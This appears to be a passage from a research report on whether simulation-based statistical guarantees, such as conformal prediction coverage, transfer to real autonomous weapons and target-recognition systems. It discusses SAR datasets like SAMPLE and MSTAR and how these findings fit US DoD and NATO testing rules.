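Calibration and test runs came from the same simulator, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that the bound holds for a real aircraft. Feldman and colleagues assume that the real aircraft's parameters are a new draw from the simulated range. If a fifth of the real aircraft that would become unsafe had parameters outside that range, and the monitor missed all of them, the miss rate could reach 28% despite a 10% limit.

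Even if the assumption holds, the 10% is an average over aircraft that the simulator might draw. In the flight model, an aircraft's parameters determine its path through the manoeuvre, so a pilot who flew the same manoeuvre ten times in one aircraft would get the warning in time on all ten flights or on none.

### Sandia's framework and its drone detector

Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, propose a scale for certifying AI systems that act in the physical world. The team works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their example scale for robustness runs from informal testing at level 1 to mathematical proof at level 5. Level 4 requires formal statistical guarantees, such as conformal prediction with a specified coverage. The developer must have validated the guarantee "across operational domain" and monitor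 the system in use.

Sandia's case study, a system that detects drones in images, has not reached that level. Sandia generates synthetic images with control over the drone's type and pose, the weather, the terrain and distractions such as birds. It measures uncertainty mainly by training several models and comparing their answers. It then generates more images of the kinds the models are uncertain about, retrains and measures again. The preliminary finding is that the detector is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high. This is useful for deciding when to alert an operator, but it does not establish coverage.

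This loop can find weaknesses only in conditions that the image generator can produce. Darling and colleagues leave open how much synthetic testing is enough to claim adequate coverage of the possible scenarios.

### Paired radar images of military vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from many radar pulses sent by a moving aircraft or satellite, and it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle's radar image varies greatly with the viewing angle, the ground under it and small changes such as a turned turret. Nobody can measure every combination, so developers of target classifiers rely heavily on simulation.

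SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) is a public dataset that the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), it contains about 1,300 pairs of synthetic and measured images. Its ten vehicle types include the T-72 and M1 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the M35 truck. The radar points 14 to 17 degrees below horizontal, and the images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle.

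Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), from the engineering company Scalian and the French defence ministry, warn in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that the SAMPLE dataset is too favourable a test. SAMPLE's makers matched the simulations to the measured vehicles using detailed knowledge that a force in combat would rarely have. The dataset also leaves out views from directly in front, behind and the side, which may be the hardest. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), an earlier paper by Camus and two colleagues, points out that SAMPLE's makers also shifted the measured images to line up with the synthetic ones. This can't be done in the field, because it requires knowing which vehicle is in the image.

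Other researchers stress how different the two halves of SAMPLE are. *Soft Segmented Randomization* describes visible differences in the background, which the simulator modelled as uniform rough ground. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) calls the discrepancy substantial and uses SAMPLE to test how well a model performs on unfamiliar data. Both views can be right, since the simulated vehicles may be unusually accurate while the ground around them is not.

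The table lists accuracy on measured images for classifiers that trained wholly or mostly on synthetic ones.

| Training images | Measured test images | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE, synthetic | SAMPLE | almost 95% | Camus and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Synthetic, slightly less favourable scenario | not specified | 66% | Camus and colleagues, citing their own earlier work |
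| MOCEM simulator | MSTAR | almost 71% | Camus and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Salsa simulator, no tuning to the measured vehicles | MSTAR | 86–87% | Camus and colleagues |
| SAMPLE+, synthetic only | SAMPLE+ | 43.2% | Flynn and colleagues |
| SAMPLE+, synthetic and 250 measured | SAMPLE+ | 86.2% | Flynn and colleagues |

MSTAR is an older public collection of measured radar images, and SAMPLE+ is SAMPLE with extra vehicles from MSTAR. The last two rows come from *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) by Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, two of whom work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The figures in those rows count only the ten target types. The studies used different classifiers and test sets, so the table can't be used to rank the simulators, but it shows how much a result depends on the test.

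The simulated ground makes a large difference because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil around it. When Camus and colleagues left these echoes out of the simulation, accuracy on MSTAR was 78%. It was 79% with flat ground and between 82% and 86% with each of nine kinds of rough ground. Finding the best kind required testing on the measured images. Training on a mixture of all nine gave 86.5%, as good as the best single choice, without needing to know the ground in advance. However, Camus and colleagues believe that all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field, in which case the measured images test only one location.

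The simulator produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, so the amount of simulated data was hardly a constraint. But about 13% of the measured images still got the wrong label.

Flynn and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of 25 models raised accuracy from 86.2% to 92.2% when the training data included 250 measured images, but lowered it from 43.2% to 35.2% when the training data were all synthetic. Agreement among models trained on data from the same simulator is therefore weak evidence that they are right about real images, which is a concern for the uncertainty measure in Sandia's drone detector.

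Their test also included vehicles that were not on the target list, which the classifier should have rejected. For a weapon, these could be civilian vehicles. Even with 250 measured images and 25 models, accuracy over all the vehicles was only 74–76%, largely because the system classified many of the vehicles not on the list as targets.

### Has anyone tested coverage on SAMPLE?

No published test appears to have calibrated a conformal method on SAMPLE's synthetic images and checked its coverage on the measured ones. The closest work, *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024), produced prediction sets for radar target classifiers at a user-defined error rate, including for vehicles the classifier had never seen. But it used a small amount of measured data in training and calibration, so it did not rely on simulation alone.

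SAMPLE would suit the missing test well. A developer could train on the 806 synthetic images at 14 to 16 degrees, calibrate on the 539 synthetic images at 17 degrees, and check coverage on the 539 matching measured images. Because the angles are the same, any loss of coverage beyond chance would come from the simulator. If the images were independent, chance would typically move the result by about two percentage points, so a loss of ten points would be obvious. The images are not fully independent, since they show the same few vehicles from neighbouring angles.

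The pairs could also supply the two limits that Aolaritei and colleagues use for robust conformal prediction. The developer would compute the nonconformity scores of each synthetic image and its measured counterpart. If the two scores differ by at most 0.04 in 95% of pairs, then δ is 0.04 and ε is 0.05 for that classifier on these images. These limits would probably be too small for a simulator built without SAMPLE's detailed knowledge of the vehicles, so a developer should not reuse them for a new target.

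### What the US rules require

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version), requires testing to show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive sets no maximum failure probability, no confidence level and no limit on the gap between simulation and combat.

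It does require a weapon to complete an engagement within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

The Department of Defense has newer, more detailed rules on operational testing, which takes place under realistic conditions of use. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both took effect on December 9, 2024. A companion manual, 5000.102, covers the accreditation of simulations.

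CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how. Two recent guidebooks cover testing during development: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which is for systems with little or no involvement of human operators.

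For large programmes, DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists what the test plan must contain, including where the tests will use simulation and how the testers will verify, validate and accredit it. Verification checks that the simulator does what its designers specified. Validation checks how well it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulator for a specific purpose, so accreditation for one kind of engagement doesn't extend to another. The requirement covers this process but sets no numerical standard for realism.

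US law also prevents simulation from fully replacing operational testing. Under Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapon programme can't proceed beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, and an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation doesn't count as operational testing.

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require AI applications to have explicit, well-defined use cases and to be tested and assured within them. These use cases resemble the stated domain of use that a conformal guarantee needs, but the principles set no error rate.

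### How the five answers fit these rules

Basing the guarantee on live trials fits best, because the law already requires some live testing of major weapons. Paired runs would also provide evidence for validating the simulator.

DAU says that tests must stress a system to at least the limits of its mission profile, the document that describes how and in what conditions a force expects to use it, so the trials are not a random sample of expected use. Suppose that 5% of expected engagements involve heavy jamming, and the tester assigns 10 of 30 live trials to it. If all 30 succeed, the failure rate under jamming is at most 26% with 95% confidence. A random sample would include only one or two trials with jamming and give almost no information about that failure rate. But assigning 10 trials to jamming leaves only 20 for the other 95% of engagements, so the bound for the whole profile rises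 from 9.5% with a random sample to about 13%.

Reweighting also fits, since the mission profile can supply the expected share of each condition, but the developer would still have to validate the simulator separately in each one.

The rules don't clearly provide for an assumed radius. A developer could include one in the case for accrediting the simulator, but the accrediting officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

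The directive requires new verification and testing when a system changes after initial operational testing, to make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded. Recalibration in use may conflict with this requirement, because each threshold update after an engagement could count as a change. Testers could instead treat the update rule as part of the system and test it on a range of outcomes, including false damage reports.

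A sceptical developer who refuses to estimate a failure probability for combat could still comply with the directive, which requires evidence from realistic tests but no such estimate. The developer could report results for each tested condition and leave senior officials to judge the remaining risk.
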